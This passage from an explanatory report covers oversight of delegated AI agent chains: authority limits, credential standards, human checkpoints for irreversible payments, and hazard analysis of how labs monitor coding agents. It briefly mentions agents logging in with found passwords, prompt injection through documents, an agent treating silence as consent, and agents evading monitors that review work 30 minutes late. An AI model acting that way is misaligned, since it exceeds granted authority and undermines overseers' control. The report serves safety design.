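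The approach also depends on the tools. An agent that finds a haulier's password logs in with whatever access the password gives, and the portal cannot detect that the manager never approved the login. Besanson wants every tool to check the authority of the whole chain, but a company can't impose that on somebody else's website.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. No action broke a hard rule when the software could tell exactly whether an action was forbidden. When he made the checks less reliable, the results were consistent with violations rising in line with the checks' errors. Software can easily check a £50,000 limit exactly, but not a ban on "unreasonable" payments.

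Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, treats authority as a quantity instead of a list of permitted actions. The delegation degree $\alpha$ runs from 0, where a sub-agent only makes recommendations, to 1, where it acts alone. Software learns to lower $\alpha$ when the situation looks risky, while keeping the probability of a safe decision at or above a chosen level. Sun also uses these degrees to divide responsibility among the $k$ sub-agents in a chain:

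$$w_j = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_j\,(1 - \alpha_{j+1}) \quad \text{for } j < k, \qquad w_k = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_k.$$

With degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the three sub-agents' shares are 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36. These add up to $\alpha_1$, here 0.9, and not to one, as Sun states they always do. The missing 0.1 presumably belongs to the agent that delegated first. Sun had not yet run the planned experiments, and it is unclear how anyone would measure a degree such as 0.8. The formula also assigns responsibility to programs, which cannot pay damages, so a company would still have to decide which people are responsible for them.

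### Proof of who authorised what

Within one company, a gateway can keep track of the whole chain, but proving the chain to an outsider is much harder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an April survey of standards and products, found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third handover or at the fourth, where the Northgate payment agent was.

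The most common standard, OAuth 2.0, works well for one handover. For example, a user lets a program read her calendar, the program receives a digital token, and the calendar service checks it. With a newer extension, the token names both the user and the agent acting for her. Longer chains are harder to check because no widely used token records every handover in a form that a service can verify. Services also describe permissions in different terms, so their software cannot automatically check that a permission has narrowed at each step. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is meant to cover longer chains, but in April its security section was still a placeholder.

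Many companies have not yet dealt with the first handover. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If ten agents use the same key, a log that records the key cannot show which agent acted.

Even with a perfect proof of authority, an agent taken over by hidden instructions in a document would keep its valid credentials and pass every check. Otsuka and colleagues regard this as a deeper problem than missing standards, because a credential can prove which agent is acting but not why.

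The lack of a shared record becomes more serious when agents have different owners. Suppose the manager's agent asks a haulier's agent for a quote, and the haulier's agent asks a third company's agent to calculate the fuel cost. The manager's company can log its own question and the reply. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that would make the three companies' logs consistent, or even put them in the same format. Legally requiring each company to keep logs would not solve this by itself. Besanson suggests that a company use a gateway to label all incoming information with its source, so that software can refuse to base risky actions on information from outside. This would protect the manager from some bad information, but she still couldn't see how the haulier's agent arrived at the quote.

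### Google DeepMind's "intelligent delegation"

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, combines many of these measures in one design. The researchers argue that delegating a task involves not only splitting it up but also deciding how much authority goes with it, who is responsible for the outcome and how anyone will check it. The paper is a proposal and draws much of its support from research on human organisations.

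One of its rules is that an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent has to keep splitting the task until the pieces are small enough to check. This works well for code that comes with tests. But splitting a task doesn't make a phrase like "from time to time" easier to interpret. Each split may also add a level to the tree, so the rule can conflict with a cap on depth.

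The design also deals with agents that cannot watch one another. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no access to C. So B checks C's work, signs a report on it and passes the report up, and A checks whether B did its checking properly. The signature stops B from later denying or changing the report, but the report may still be wrong. In the contract review, if an agent signed a statement that contract 612 was fine when it was not, the manager would know which agent had been wrong. This checking therefore helps more with tracing blame than with finding errors, and it relies on AI overseers at every level.

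Tomašev and colleagues take another idea from management research, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In a long chain, each agent may receive an instruction that looks acceptable by itself and carry it out without asking whether it still matches what the person wanted. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous. The payment agent that found two Northgates could easily have done this. However, this only works if the agent recognises the ambiguity, and the agent on contract 612 saw nothing unusual in the fuel clause.

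For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from the person. Accepting liability makes sense only if the agent has a company behind it that can pay. All the agents in the contract review belong to the manager's own company, so only stopping for fresh authority would help her.

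### Making irreversible actions wait

Requiring fresh authority from a person is most valuable just before an action that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents draft an email freely but require a person's explicit confirmation before an agent sends money or deletes a database. The person needs to understand only that action, not the whole system, while there is still time to stop it.

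Such a checkpoint works only if it is rare, because people check less carefully after many prompts, as Anthropic's testers did. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue. They want the system to let routine steps through and require a written reason or direct intervention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which gives this approach some support.

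If the 1,111 agents take 50 actions each and one action in 1,000 is irreversible, the manager gets about 56 requests. At five minutes each, answering them takes less than five hours. If the software asked her about every action, answering would take more than two years of full-time work.

Somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible, which is not always obvious. Letting an outside company's agent read a file is irreversible, for example, because nobody can make the agent forget what it has read. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. One agent in the Hugging Face attack took silence as consent, but at a human checkpoint silence should count as a refusal.

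A company can also make an action reversible by delaying it. If the software held all payments until five o'clock, the manager could look through the list of firms that her company had not paid for a year, which would include Northgate Freight. A delay of a few hours matters little for hauliers' invoices but could matter a great deal for an agent that trades shares.

People who only handle exceptions may lose the skill to judge them, as Bainbridge warned. Tomašev and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system occasionally give people work that agents could have done. The manager might read a few haulage contracts herself each month. This would take longer, but she would be more likely to recognise a bad contract.

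### Looking for hazards beforehand

Checkpoints and permissions protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have methods for finding dangers that arise from interactions between parts, even when every part works as intended. One of these methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control.

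An analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The next step is to examine each command in the diagram. A command can be dangerous in four ways:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The analyst then turns each danger into a design rule. For the command "pay this firm", one danger is that the system issues it for the wrong firm. The analyst would ask how that could happen and would probably think of old entries in the supplier file. The rule might be that a person must confirm any payment to a firm the company has not paid in the past year. The analyst could write this rule without imagining two firms called Northgate, although the danger is easier to see in hindsight.

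*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA. The hazards identified included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with errors still unresolved. Both are ordinary problems that a fixed rule in the software can address.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a study in which researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI used three safety methods to examine how AI developers oversee their own coding agents. The researchers described a typical developer, based on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but none responsible for withdrawing that approval, or for pausing or restricting a model. That gap resembles what happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff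 saw the agents' message board and let the test continue.

The analysis also found that OpenAI's monitor reviewed coding agents' work about 30 minutes after a session, by which time someone might already have merged the code. People who reviewed the code also read the agent's explanation of it, which made them more likely to accept the agent's view. When a developer switched to a new model, the monitor kept applying rules written for the old one.

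The researchers saw only public documents, so someone inside each company may well hold the powers that looked unassigned. Some details may be out of date, since Anthropic later reported checking every action on its main internal platform before it happens. One of the three methods assumes that things go wrong while people do their best under pressure. Help Net Security notes that this assumption fails if an agent is deliberately evading its controls.

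These methods take a lot of expert work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which appears to be the paper behind that article, one language model generated the accident scenarios for the STPA analysis and another sorted them into types. This makes the method practical for larger systems, but the hazards it finds then depend partly on which scenarios the model generates.

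### Standards that are still being written

A company that wants to adopt these measures has little detailed official guidance. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, but Otsuka and colleagues describe it as principles-based. An earlier, more specific document from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency calls for short-lived credentials and a register of trusted agents, and rules out passing privileges between agents without explicit authorisation. A companion discussion paper lists agent identity and delegation as unsolved problems.

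In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It names five areas, including authorisation and the ability to prove who took an action. As of April, it offered no instructions that an engineer could implement. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also started a separate initiative on agent standards in February. Common standards would help most with agents from different owners, because no single company can solve that problem with its own gateway.

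### Whether companies would keep the limits

Competition may push companies to abandon even good standards. A company can finish its contract review sooner by removing its depth cap, and it needs fewer staff if it drops its checkpoints. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same pressure to lead agents in competitive markets to skip expensive checks. They propose making checks mandatory for work such as payments and health data. They also worry that only people who can afford safety will get it, and that poorer users could be left with agents nobody has checked.

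Strict rules can backfire inside a company as well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that employees whose useful agents get blocked may run them where the company doesn't log them. In the survey they cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents. If a rule slows people down, the company also needs to give them an easy, approved way to use agents.

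Anthropic's automated replacement for most permission prompts suggests that dropping a human check does not always make a system less safe. Companies also gain much more from dropping some measures than others. Cutting the number of agents by nine-tenths may make a job take several times as long, whereas the gateway adds a fraction of a millisecond to a tool call. Competition therefore gives companies much less reason to abandon records than limits on the number of agents. A legal minimum for records would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could pick any payment and ask to see who requested it, which agent made it and under whose authority.
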